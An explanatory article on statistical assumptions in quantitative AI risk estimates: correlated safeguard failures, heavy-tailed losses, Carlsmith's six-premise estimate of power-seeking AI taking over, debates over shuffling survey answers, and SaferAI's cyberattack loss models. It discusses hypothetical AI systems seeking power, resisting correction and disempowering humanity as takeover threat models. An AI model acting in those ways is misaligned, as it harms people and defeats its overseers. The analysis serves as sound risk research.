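# Independence and thin-tail assumptions in quantitative AI risk estimates

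## What independence, stationarity and thin tails mean in a risk calculation

A quantitative AI risk estimate puts a number on how likely AI systems are to cause some harm, how large the harm would be, or both. Forecasters produce such numbers for catastrophes, insurers for cyber losses, and AI developers for the chance that a model misbehaves after release. Direct data are scarce because the worst events have not happened and the systems keep changing. Estimators therefore usually break the harm into pieces, put a probability or a size on each, and combine the numbers with arithmetic.

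An analyst who multiplies the failure rates of two safeguards assumes that they fail independently. An analyst who applies a failure rate from a test to next year's use assumes stationarity, meaning that next year will resemble the test. Averaging past losses to predict future ones works well only if the losses have a thin tail, meaning that no single loss can dwarf the rest. Each assumption is sometimes true or close to true. When one is false, the error may be trivial or as large as a factor of a thousand, and the estimate may be too high or too low.

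### Multiplying probabilities

Two events, A and B, are independent when learning that one happened does not change the probability of the other. The probability of B given that A has happened is a conditional probability, written P(B | A).

Suppose a developer sends 1,000 harmful requests through two filters. Filters A and B each miss 100 of them, a miss rate of 10%, but B misses 40 of the 100 requests that A misses. The conditional probability that B misses a request, given that A has missed it, is therefore 40% rather than 10%. The filters are not independent, because requests that get past one tend to get past the other.

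How often do both miss? The product rule gives the answer:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

In this example, that is 10% × 40% = 4%, or 40 requests, which matches the count. The rule always holds because it rearranges the definition of conditional probability. It extends to any number of events, as long as each new factor is conditional on everything before it: P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B), and so on. The shortcut P(A) × P(B) is valid only when A and B are independent. For the two filters, it gives 1%, a quarter of the true figure.

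A forecaster can multiply a string of probabilities without assuming independence, as long as they estimate how likely each step is given that all the earlier steps have happened. The mistake is to judge each step on its own and then multiply.

The separate probabilities of several events limit the probability that all of them occur, even if we don't know how the events depend on each other. This joint probability is at most that of the least likely event. It is at least one minus the sum of the probabilities that each event does not occur, or zero if that result is negative. If four steps each have a probability of 90%, for example, independence gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, for all four. The bounds are 60% and 90%, so the independent figure cannot be badly wrong. The relative error can be far larger for rare events. If three safeguards each fail one time in a thousand, independence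 gives one joint failure in a billion, while the upper bound is one in a thousand, a million times higher.

The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum of them all, or 1 if the sum is larger. For the same three safeguards, the bounds are 0.1% and 0.3%. Independence gives almost exactly 0.3%, so wrongly assuming it puts the estimate off by at most a factor of three.

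The two kinds of question also err in opposite directions. For two events,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

where "A or B" includes the case of both. If the separate probabilities stay fixed, anything that makes the events coincide more often makes it less likely, by the same amount, that at least one occurs. The two filters both miss 4% of requests instead of 1%; at least one of them misses 16% instead of 19%. Three percentage points quadruple the first figure and take less than a sixth off the second.

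When failures or hazards are positively correlated in this way, assuming independence overstates the protection from several safeguards that must all fail before harm occurs, and understates the probability of a catastrophe that requires every step in a chain. It also overstates the probability of harm from a list of hazards when any one of them is enough to cause it. Negative correlation reverses these errors. For example, if engineers build a second filter to catch what the first one misses, the rate at which both fail may be lower than the product of their miss rates.

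### A shared cause

Why would safeguards fail together? Often because one condition defeats them all: a common supplier, a common power line, a trick that works on every model trained on similar data. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a very simple model captures most of it. With probability c, a shared condition makes every component fail. Otherwise the components fail independently, each with probability q. For n components,

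P(all fail) = c + (1 − c) × q^n

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − c) × (1 − q)^n

If each component fails 1% of the time overall, and a tenth of those failures come from the shared condition, then c is 0.1% and q is about 0.9%.

| Components | All fail, if independent | All fail, with shared cause | At least one fails, if independent | At least one fails, with shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
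| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% | 1.99% | 1.89% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.1001% | 2.97% | 2.78% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000% | 3.94% | 3.65% |

With three components, the chance of total failure is a thousand times what independence gives, even though nine in ten failures are still unrelated to the shared condition. Adding more components hardly helps, because the chance of total failure can never drop below c. In defence in depth, where several safeguards are used so that harm occurs only if all of them fail, c soon matters far more than the quality of each safeguard as more are added. An input that is hard for every component has much the same effect as a broken part that they share.

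Nuclear engineers have built this into their routine calculations. The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes the simplest version, the beta-factor model. It splits a component's failure probability Q into an independent part, (1 − β) × Q, and a part βQ in which the whole group goes down at once. In the table above β is 0.1. The model ignores cases where two components out of three fail together, so the commission's own plant models use a finer one, with factors α1, α2 and α3 for the shares of failure events that disable exactly one, two or three components. If one working component out of three is enough, the system fails with probability

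(α1Q)^3 + 3/2 × (α1Q) × (α2Q) + α3Q

With a Q of 1% and illustrative shares of 97%, 2% and 1%, the result is about one in 10,000, compared with one in a million under independence. Nearly all of the result comes from the last term, which represents events that disable all three.

Correcting for dependence can overstate the risk. Some of the commission's models assumed that equipment in neighbouring reactor units was as tightly coupled as equipment within one unit. A preliminary review of 341 common-cause events from 1989 to 2021 found that only about 10% involved similar components across units, and the handbook concludes that those models overestimate the risk, in some cases significantly. It instructs analysts to multiply the cross-unit factors by 0.1 until better figures exist. The same models also leave out common causes that link different systems within a unit, which lowers their risk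 estimates. Even with three decades of recorded failures, the size of c is partly a matter of judgement.

### When the odds change

A process is stationary if its probabilities stay the same over time and between testing and use. It can be stationary without being independent, or the reverse. Weather in a stable climate is roughly stationary, because the share of rainy days stays the same from one decade to the next, but it is not independent, because wet days tend to follow wet days. The failures of a machine that is slowly wearing out can be independent but not stationary, if its chance of failing rises over time but does not depend on what happened the day before.

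Human opponents violate both independence and stationarity because they learn. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI model that detects phishing, the fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Attackers use what went wrong in their first 100 attempts to shape the 101st, so it is naive to treat every attempt as an independent draw with the same odds.

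Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting through. If that chance stays constant, the probability of at least one breach in 200 attempts is 18%. If the attackers learn enough from the first 100 attempts to raise the chance to 1% for each of the second 100, the probability is 67%. Touzet and colleagues conclude that the naive model underestimates the risk of a breach, which is right if the defender doesn't adapt. But a defender who retrains the detector on the failed attempts may lower the attackers' chance of success, and the original rate would then overestimate the risk. Data from the test period cannot show which side will learn faster.

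### Losses without a typical size

Many risk estimates need to cover how large a loss would be, in money or lives, as well as whether it happens. These estimates depend on the tail of the distribution, which is the part that holds the rare, extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, larger outcomes become rare so fast that no single one dominates the total. Human height has a thin tail, so adding the tallest person alive to a crowd of a thousand barely moves the average. A heavy tail shrinks more slowly than an exponential curve, so a few outcomes can dominate the total. Wealth has a heavy tail, and one billionaire in the crowd can own more than everybody else in it combined.

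For many heavy tails, the chance of exceeding a large size x falls as x to the power minus a, where a is called the tail exponent. A smaller exponent means a heavier tail. With an exponent of 3, a loss ten times as large is a thousand times rarer, but with an exponent of 1.2 it is only about 16 times rarer. Under the bell curve, the chance of landing more than 2 standard deviations above the average is about 2%, and the chance of landing more than 20 above it is a decimal with 88 zeros after the point.

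Some heavy-tailed distributions have no power-law exponent. One is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, and its tail eventually falls off faster than any power. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, shows that the lognormal behaves much like a bell curve when its spread is small, but quickly becomes equivalent, for practical purposes, to a power law as the spread grows. How heavy the tail is therefore depends on the spread the analyst chooses.

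The average loss depends heavily on the exponent. If losses follow a power law with exponent a down to some minimum (a Pareto distribution), the average is a/(a − 1) times that minimum. This is 1.5 times the minimum at an exponent of 3, 6 times at 1.2, and 11 times at 1.1. At 1 or below, the average is infinite. Mistaking 1.1 for 1.2 cuts the estimated average nearly in half, and a modest dataset is not enough to distinguish the two reliably.

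Averaging the observed losses instead of estimating the exponent can give a result far from the true average when much of the expected loss comes from rare events. Suppose an incident normally costs $1,000, but one in 10,000 costs $10 million. The true average is about $2,000, and half of it comes from the rare event. A record of 1,000 incidents has a 90% chance of containing no rare event. Its average is then $1,000, half the true value, and the data have no scatter that would reveal the error. If the rare event appears once, the average jumps to about $11,000, so no record of that length gives an average near $2,000.

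Taleb (2020), in *What You See and What You Don't See*, works out how much of the average lies, in expectation, beyond the largest loss observed. For a Pareto distribution and n observations, the formula implies a share of

n^−(1 − 1/a) × Γ(2 − 1/a)

where Γ is the gamma function, which here only contributes a factor between about 0.89 and 1. With an exponent of 1.2 and 1,000 observations, about 29% of the true average lies in territory that nobody has seen. A million observations still leave 9% there.

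Heavy tails do not make new records more frequent, but they do make the margins larger. As Taleb notes, the chance that a new observation exceeds all n earlier ones is about 1/n whatever the tail. With a tail exponent of 1.2, a loss that beats the record is on average six times as large as the old record, while under a bell curve it is usually only slightly larger.

Taleb also writes, slightly too strongly, that the observed average "will necessarily be underestimating" the true one when the tail is on the side of large losses. Most single samples do underestimate it, and an analyst has only one sample. But the rare sample that includes a giant loss overestimates it by so much that the average over many repeated samples comes out right.

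More data reduces the error of an average, but slowly. For a bell curve, halving the typical error takes four times as many observations. Taleb's 2018 paper gives the corresponding rule for stable distributions, the family that sums of heavy-tailed quantities approach. The error of a sum of n terms grows as n to the power 1/a, where a is the tail exponent and lies between 1 and 2. Dividing by n gives the error of the average, which can be used to calculate how many more observations are needed to halve it.

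| Tail exponent | Share of the average beyond the largest of 1,000 losses | Extra data needed to halve the error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9% | 4 times, eventually |
| 1.5 | 9% | 8 times |
| 1.2 | 29% | 64 times |
| 1.1 | 51% | about 2,000 times |

The word "eventually" in the first row is there because averaging takes longer to reduce the error when losses have fat tails. By Taleb's figures, averaging 100 Pareto losses with an exponent of 3 reduces the error to about 15% of its starting value, compared with 10% for losses that follow a bell curve.

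Real losses have a finite average because they have a ceiling: no cyberattack can destroy more wealth than exists. *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena* (2015) examines the case where the ceiling is so far above every observed loss that the data look like a power law with an exponent below 1, which would wrongly imply an infinite average. The observed average is still a poor guide, because the true average depends on the ceiling, which the data don't show. For example, if losses start at $1 million and have an exponent of 0.8, the average is about $75 million with a ceiling of $1 trillion and about $195 million with a ceiling of $100 trillion, and an analyst could defend either figure from the same records.

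### Small failures that add up

A total can be heavy-tailed even when every individual loss is small. Suppose 10,000 companies use the same AI system, and each has a 1% chance per year of a failure that costs it $1 million. If the failures are independent, the yearly total is about $100 million, give or take $10 million, and a total of $200 million is practically impossible. If instead half of each company's risk comes from a flaw in the shared system that hits every company at once, the expected total is still $100 million, but the actual total is around $50 million in most years and about $10 billion in roughly one year out of 200.

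Averaging over many companies cancels only the luck peculiar to each, so the luck they share still affects the total in full. In the example, the shared flaw has only one size, so the total's distribution has a single spike far out in the tail. If flaws vary widely in how many companies they reach, with small ones common and vast ones rare, the total has the same spread, up to the point where every company has failed.

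Contagion can also produce a heavy tail. If each failure causes m further failures on average, a single initial failure grows into a cascade with an average size of 1/(1 − m), which is 2 failures if m is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. As m approaches 1, the distribution of cascade sizes approaches a power law with a tail exponent of one half, which has an infinite average if the population is unlimited. Each individual failure is still small, so an insurer that studied claims one at a time would find nothing unusual about them.

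Dependence between a model's inputs matters in a similar way. Suppose the yearly loss is the number of attacks times the cost of each, and an analyst gives even odds to 1 or 10 attacks and even odds to a cost of $1 million or $10 million each. If the two are independent, the expected loss is about $30 million, and the chance of the worst case, a $100 million loss, is one in four. If the years with many attacks are also the years with costly ones, the expected loss is about $50 million and the chance of the worst case is one in two. If the years with many attacks are always the years with cheap ones, the loss is $10 million every year.

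In a Monte Carlo simulation, the analyst draws the uncertain inputs at random many times to obtain a distribution of the output, but must still decide beforehand whether to draw them independently and how likely extreme values are. Companies that put a price on cyber risk often run such simulations with a framework called FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which breaks a risk into factors and uses them to calculate an expected loss in dollars. Touzet and colleagues observe that, to keep the computation manageable, applied versions often assume that the factors are independent and that the inputs experts supply have light-tailed or bounded distributions. They write that these assumptions can understate extreme losses and losses that accumulate across connected systems if dependence and heavy tails are present, but they do not measure by how much. They also find that published attempts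 to quantify AI risk tend to overlook dependencies between the probabilities of different events.

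## A six-step estimate of AI catastrophe, with and without independent steps

One of the most discussed estimates of the risk from AI is a product of six probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimates the probability that AI systems with faulty objectives will permanently take power from humanity by 2070. These systems would outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve.

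Carlsmith split the story into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
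| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith treated the resulting 5% as a rough estimate. Using low-end and high-end values for the premises moved it between about 1% and 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. In May 2022 he added a note raising the total to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the six premises. Raising the third premise from 40% to 60% and the fifth from 40% to 55% would be enough, giving 10.6%. Both totals reflect his judgement at the time and are now of interest mostly for the method he used.

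The calculation does not assume that the steps are independent, because each factor is conditional on everything before it. If the pressures that lead companies to build risky systems also lead them to deploy those systems carelessly, the 65% for the fourth premise should reflect that. Carlsmith accounted for this, writing that the probability of harmful failures "goes up a lot" once the second and third premises hold.

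The product is still a lower bound, because a power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises is false. Someone might build it out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such routes. In an online discussion of the report, he doubted that they make up more than half of the risk. If he is right, including them would at most double the 5%.

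### Shuffling the answers of 42 people

Other people introduced the independence assumption when they reused the model. In 2022 a health economist writing under the pseudonym Froolow entered an essay called "Dissolving AI Risk" in a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, a foundation, which offered prizes for changing its mind about AI. The fund put the chance of catastrophe at 15% once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, and considered a move below 7% or above 35% a major update.

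Froolow surveyed readers of three online communities interested in AI risk, asking for a probability at each step of Carlsmith's model. The questions followed the contest rather than the original report, so they had no 2070 deadline and excluded catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Forty-two people answered, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree.

Froolow then built 5,000 synthetic forecasts. For each one, a program separately picked a random respondent's answer to each question in the model and multiplied the answers together. About half of the forecasts were below 3%, and about one in 20 were 50% or more.

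The distribution is lopsided because a single low answer makes the product small, and no later answer can raise it. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves the product at 1.3%.

The simple mean of the 5,000 forecasts was about 9.6%, which would not have counted as a major update for the fund. Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of odds, which is the nth root of the product of the n forecasts' odds, p/(1 − p), converted back to a probability. For two forecasts of 1% and 50%, the simple mean is 25.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 9.1%.

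The 1.6% therefore depends both on shuffling answers between people and on averaging geometrically.

Shuffling can combine an optimist's fifth answer with a pessimist's first four, producing a forecast that nobody made. It assumes that a person's answers to different questions are independent, which is false if, for example, people who expect safe AI to be hard to build also expect a rogue AI to be hard to stop. Multiplying one person's own answers doesn't need this assumption, because their later answers are already conditional on the earlier steps.

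The effect on the simple mean follows from an identity that appears in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article from a project on modelling the risks of advanced AI. For two answers x and y,

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

where E is the mean across respondents. The covariance, cov(x, y), is positive when people who answer high on one question tend to answer high on the other. Shuffling sets it to zero.

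A commenter on Froolow's essay gave an extreme example. One forecaster answers 10% at all six steps, for a total risk of one in a million. Another answers 99% at all six, for a total of 94%. The simple mean of the two totals is 47%. Shuffling the forecasters' answers independently at each step leaves each step's average at 54.5% but lowers the mean of the products to 0.545^6, or 2.6%.

The commenter compared the 47% with 0.4%, which is the geometric mean of odds of the two intact forecasts. That drop comes entirely from changing the type of average, so the comparison makes shuffling look even worse than it is. Shuffling and taking the geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%.

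| | Simple mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters, answers kept together | 47% | 0.4% |
| Two forecasters, answers shuffled | 2.6% | 0.1% |
| Froolow's survey, answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Froolow's survey, answers shuffled | 9.6% | 1.6% |

The last two rows come from a check that Froolow ran at another commenter's suggestion. Shuffling cut the survey's simple mean by 44% and its geometric mean by about 30%. Switching from the simple mean to the geometric mean lowered the estimate much more, from 17.3% to 2.3%, even with each respondent's answers kept together.

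A geometric mean is also poor at detecting dependence. The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the average of a sum doesn't depend on how its terms are paired, so shuffling doesn't change the geometric mean of probabilities. It does change the geometric mean of odds a little, mainly because odds and probabilities diverge when the risk is high.

Some of the gap in the survey may come from missing answers rather than dependence. Froolow pointed out that the missing answers would keep the two calculations from matching perfectly even if people's answers were unrelated.

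The reviews of Carlsmith's report allow a comparison without that problem. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen people to review the report and give their own probabilities, and nine gave a number for every premise. Multiplying each person's probabilities together and averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. Shuffling their answers lowers this to 5.6%, so assuming independence again cuts the estimate by about half. Nine people are a small sample, and Open Philanthropy did not choose them at random.

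Froolow had already conceded in the essay that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". In reply to the check, Froolow judged the error too large to ignore but not large enough to invalidate the approach, since the uncertainty already spans an order of magnitude or more. The survey answers correlated more than chance would explain, but mostly on how hard it is to align an AI, meaning to get it to pursue the objectives its makers intend. A version of the model that merged some of the steps still gave a similar distribution.

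That is a reasonable defence of the essay's main claim, that a large share of the distribution lies at very low risk. The intact forecasts have a geometric mean of 2.3%, so many of them must be low too. The defence gives weaker support to the claim that the risk is smaller than the fund believed. With the dependence restored, the simple mean is 17.3%, slightly above the fund's own 15%. Even the shuffled figure of 9.6% is within the range that would not have changed the fund's view much, and only the geometric mean is outside it.

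Keeping each person's answers together may also be wrong, because the survey doesn't show why some people answer high on everything. They may share a real insight into how AI will develop, in which case the correlation is information and an analyst should keep it. But they may instead be gloomy by temperament, in which case shuffling the answers removes a bias.

### Which average is the probability of catastrophe?

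Suppose that four in five possible worlds carry a 1% risk of catastrophe and the rest carry a 50% risk. In 1,000 such worlds, we would expect 8 catastrophes among the 800 low-risk worlds and 100 among the 200 high-risk ones, so the overall probability is 10.8%, the simple mean. The geometric mean of odds gives only 2.5%, and an insurer who set premiums at that rate would expect to pay out more than four times what it collected.

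Froolow described the synthetic forecasts as worlds we might live in, and under that interpretation the simple mean is the right summary. Froolow thought both the simple and geometric means were defensible and weakly preferred the geometric mean, but wanted readers to look at the whole distribution instead.

The case for the geometric mean is stronger when the numbers are opinions from people of similar competence. Its defenders cite two large empirical comparisons in which it beat both the simple mean and the median. It is also more sensitive to the difference between a 99% forecast and a far more confident 99.99% forecast, which barely affects a simple mean. But some of the same defenders recommend the simple mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Froolow's 5,000 forecasts look more like such models than like opinions, since no respondent held them.

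Even with real opinions, a single extreme answer can change the geometric mean a lot. The nine reviewers' geometric mean is 1.3%. Removing the philosopher David Thorstad, whose answers multiply to about 0.00002%, raises it to 5.2%, while the simple mean rises only from 11.2% to 12.6%. Thorstad may be right, but it is odd for a group's estimate to depend so heavily on whether one member's estimate is 0.00002% or, say, 0.1%.

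*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* contains a version of this argument that uses Carlsmith's numbers. Its model replaces each of the six probabilities with a spread of possible values and then widens the spread. The median risk falls from 5% to about 0.75%, while the mean hardly moves, because a few very high values make up for the many low ones. The median falls only because the model assumes more uncertainty about the probabilities, so the fall isn't evidence that AI is safer.

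The effect also reverses when the argument is reworded so that humanity survives only if it solves six problems, rather than perishing only if six things go wrong. More uncertainty about each step then lowers the median chance of survival, and so raises the median risk. Under either wording, the added uncertainty does not change the mean, provided that the steps are drawn independently, as they are in that model.

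Froolow borrowed the shuffling method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why we see no alien civilisations. Astronomers estimate the number of civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying uncertain factors. A falling median matters in that setting because the question is how likely the number is to be below one. Uncertainty about the factors increases that probability even if the average number of civilisations stays high. People asking for the probability of an AI catastrophe want the mean of the distribution, not the share of it below some threshold.

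### The "multiple stage fallacy"

So far the individual answers have been taken at face value. But can people produce the conditional probabilities that Carlsmith's method requires?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2016 that they usually can't. His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. After Trump had passed four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put the chance at 74%.

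Yudkowsky called the pattern the multiple stage fallacy and gave three causes. People fail to imagine how much they would have changed their minds if the earlier stages had happened. They overlook other routes to the same outcome. They also avoid assigning extreme probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. For example, 24 stages at 95% each give a product of only 29%. For the product to reach 90%, each stage would need a probability of 99.6%, which looks overconfident when considered on its own.

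The Silver example is suggestive, but it is only one election. Traders in 2016 also knew much more than that Trump had passed four stages, so the gap between 25% and 74% overstates how much Silver should have changed his estimate on that fact alone.

To see how much poor updating could matter, suppose we don't know whether AI is hard or easy to control, and give each even odds. Each of six steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 90% if AI is hard to control and 30% if it is easy. Before anything happens, every step looks 60% likely, and multiplying the six probabilities gives 4.7%.

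But each step that occurs is evidence for the hard world. The correct conditional probabilities are about 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and their product is 27%. A forecaster who conditions on every step, as the method requires, but raises each probability above the initial 60% by only half the correct amount gets 12%, less than half the correct figure.

Establishing whether forecasters really make this mistake is much harder. A later online post defending Yudkowsky's charge compared the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers across the six premises and found positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If each sign were an independent coin toss, at least 13 positives would turn up about 0.4% of the time. But the signs aren't independent, since they come from the same few people, and the post includes a warning to put almost no trust in the calculation.

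Another weakness is that reviewers who disagree about how dangerous AI is will give correlated answers even if each conditions perfectly. The correlations are therefore a good reason not to shuffle answers between people, but they are very weak evidence of whether any one person updated too little.

A more direct test compares the product of the probabilities a person gives for each step with their direct estimate of the overall risk. In Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2023), forecasters with strong records on other questions put the overall risk at 1%, but their median answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.2%.

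This looks like the multiple stage fallacy, but multiplying medians can mislead in either direction. The nine reviewers' median answers multiply to 9.6%, while the median of their individual products is 3.5%. Using one person's figures avoids this problem. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the nine, gave answers that multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. He had raised the fallacy as a concern himself, and some of the 21-point difference may reflect routes to catastrophe outside the six premises.

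Froolow's survey offers evidence on the other side, because respondents' direct estimates of the overall risk roughly matched the products of their answers for the individual steps. But they gave both in the same questionnaire, so they may have adjusted one to fit the other.

### The case for breaking the problem up

Carlsmith anticipated most of these objections. He warned that people might update too little and that extra premises could push the total down, and he tried the argument again with three premises. He gave a 65% chance that the systems would become feasible, 35% that safe versions would be much harder to build, and 20% that the resulting systems would cause an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He admits that this is a weak check because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

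His better argument is that the alternatives have biases too. Someone who judges the conclusion directly can easily forget how many things have to happen first, and some outcomes do need many conditions. To show that multiplying stages is a mistake, a critic would have to show that another method does better.

Jeff Kaufman, a programmer, responded similarly to Yudkowsky's post, which had used his estimate of the chance that cryonics works as its worst example. He said that his probabilities were conditional and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought them much less likely. He asked for more cases before anyone called the method a fallacy. In the discussion that followed, one reader recalled that top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions into stages all the time.

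Forecasters may have good reason to do this. People often overestimate the chance of dramatic events, such as a border clash turning into a war. Listing the steps in between lowers the estimate, which corrects forecasts that were too high but can make others too low.

Some reviewers thought Carlsmith had broken the wrong event into steps. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objected that asking how a catastrophe might come about leads readers to low estimates. He would rather ask how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. Nate Soares thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right.

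But an argument built that way can go wrong by the same mechanism. Suppose the same two worlds are equally likely, and the six steps are now things that must all go right for humanity to survive. A forecaster who treats the steps as independent puts survival at 4.7% and catastrophe at 95%. The correct figures are 27% and 73%, so failing to update now exaggerates the danger.

Listing separate routes to disaster can exaggerate the danger too. Ten routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of disaster if they are independent, but as little as 10% if they share a cause. People rarely write this calculation down. They are more likely to say that there are many paths to disaster and leave the reader to combine the probabilities, which makes the error harder to catch.

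Neither kind of list accounts for timing. In a later essay, Froolow revised the model so that a lasting solution to the alignment problem, or an unrelated disaster, could arrive before an AI catastrophe. With the step probabilities held at their survey averages, this lowered the risk from 9.8% to 6.7%. The size of the reduction depends on the generous assumption that alignment arrives as a single breakthrough and removes the danger completely.

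### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still multiply steps. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) has a formula with four of them:

p(doom) = p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Here p1 is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p2 that it takes over, p3 that it is badly aligned, and p4 that humans cannot correct it even though it is well aligned. Adding a second path partly addresses Yudkowsky's complaint about overlooked alternatives.

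Each probability has to be conditional on the branch that leads to it, and it is easy to enter the wrong number. If a forecaster sets both p3 and p4 at 30%, the calculated chance of doom after a takeover is 51%. But if the 30% for p4 was meant to cover all systems that resist correction, and those are the same systems that are badly aligned, the right answer is 30%. Missing the dependence makes the estimate too high in this case.

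Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, criticises a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which humanity survives unless several layers of protection all fail. He argues that someone with no idea how likely each layer is to fail should put the probability of doom higher than the model first suggests, because of how the layers relate to one another. For illustration, four layers that each have even odds of failing give a 6% probability of doom if they fail independently, but up to 50% if they tend to fail together.

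*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the difference most carefully. It calculates the probability that an AI-driven catastrophe occurs and leads to an existential outcome, such as the permanent loss of human agency. It notes that the multiplication rule doesn't require independence here. It then defines Q as the probability of avoiding every such outcome once the catastrophe has happened. Multiplying three separate probabilities of avoidance gives Q only if the events are independent given the catastrophe, and conditioning each probability on the catastrophe doesn't ensure that.

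With an illustrative 80% chance of avoiding each of the three dangers, multiplying gives a 51% chance of avoiding them all, which leaves a 49% chance of an existential outcome. That 49% would be 20% if the three dangers always occurred together, and 60% if no two of them could occur together.

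## Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack losses

Carlsmith's calculation produces a probability, but a similar chain of steps can estimate losses in dollars if the analyst adds how often people try and how much damage each success does. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models, built at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. Their scenarios range from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a state. Each model estimates the expected annual loss both for attackers without useful AI and for attackers with unrestricted access to an AI system of a given ability.

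The models multiply four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For illustration, if 200 groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000, there are 100 successes a year and the expected annual loss is $50 million. An AI system that doubles two of these factors quadruples the expected loss.

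The baseline figures come from incident reports, police and government agencies, and security companies. One specialist reviewed each model. No such records exist for the effect of AI, so the team tied its estimates to two sets of test tasks. Cybench contains puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench contains real software flaws whose finders earned a reward. Experts estimated how often a given step of the attack would succeed if a particular task were the hardest one an AI system could reliably solve.

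Nine human specialists, out of 43 the team approached, gave estimates for one scenario, in which criminals lock the files of small and medium-sized businesses and demand a ransom. Each had to give about 50, in two rounds with a discussion in between. Because this took weeks or months, the team used simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. These were five instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, each instructed to answer as a different kind of specialist.

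AI systems as capable as those of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in two. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures.

### Conditioning on the step before

In these models, an attack succeeds only if every step succeeds, so its probability is a product of conditional probabilities. The product rule requires each step's probability to be conditional on success at all earlier steps, but Murray and colleagues asked only for the probability of passing each step given success at the one just before it.

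This shortcut is exact if an attack stops at its first failure, because an attacker who has passed step five must then have passed steps one to four. It is also exact if the earlier successes give no further information about the next step. Otherwise it can be badly wrong. Suppose an attack has eight steps, and half of all targets have weak defences, where an attacker passes each step 90% of the time, while the other half have strong defences, where an attacker passes each step 40% of the time.

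| How the expert estimates each step | Calculated chance that all eight succeed |
|---|---|
| Given success at every earlier step | 22% |
| Given success at the previous step, whatever happened before it | 8% |
| Averaged over all targets | 3% |

Only the first row is correct. Attacks that reach the later steps are mostly attacks on weakly defended targets, and an expert who forgets this will underestimate the probability of success at those steps.

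The experts may well have given the right kind of estimate. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), describes the probabilities as conditional on the success of "previous steps", in the plural. But under its prompt, the simulated experts estimate the average success rate across attempts that vary in the attacker's skill and the target's defences. Any instruction to consider only the attempts that reached the step being estimated would have to be in a list of assumptions specific to that step. Without that instruction, a simulated expert could easily have made the error in the third row.

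Two features of the models limit the error from assuming independence and thin tails. First, every estimate of AI's effect is conditional on the system's test results, so a more capable AI can raise the odds of success at several steps without creating a hidden dependence between them. Second, most published results are ratios of the loss with AI to the loss without it. An error that shrinks both losses by the same factor doesn't change the ratio, but it does make the dollar estimates too low.

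The models also simplify each step to either success or failure. A step counts as a full success even if the attacker leaves traces that make later steps harder. Ignoring this dependence would make the estimate too high, unless the experts allowed for it in their later answers.

### Alternative routes

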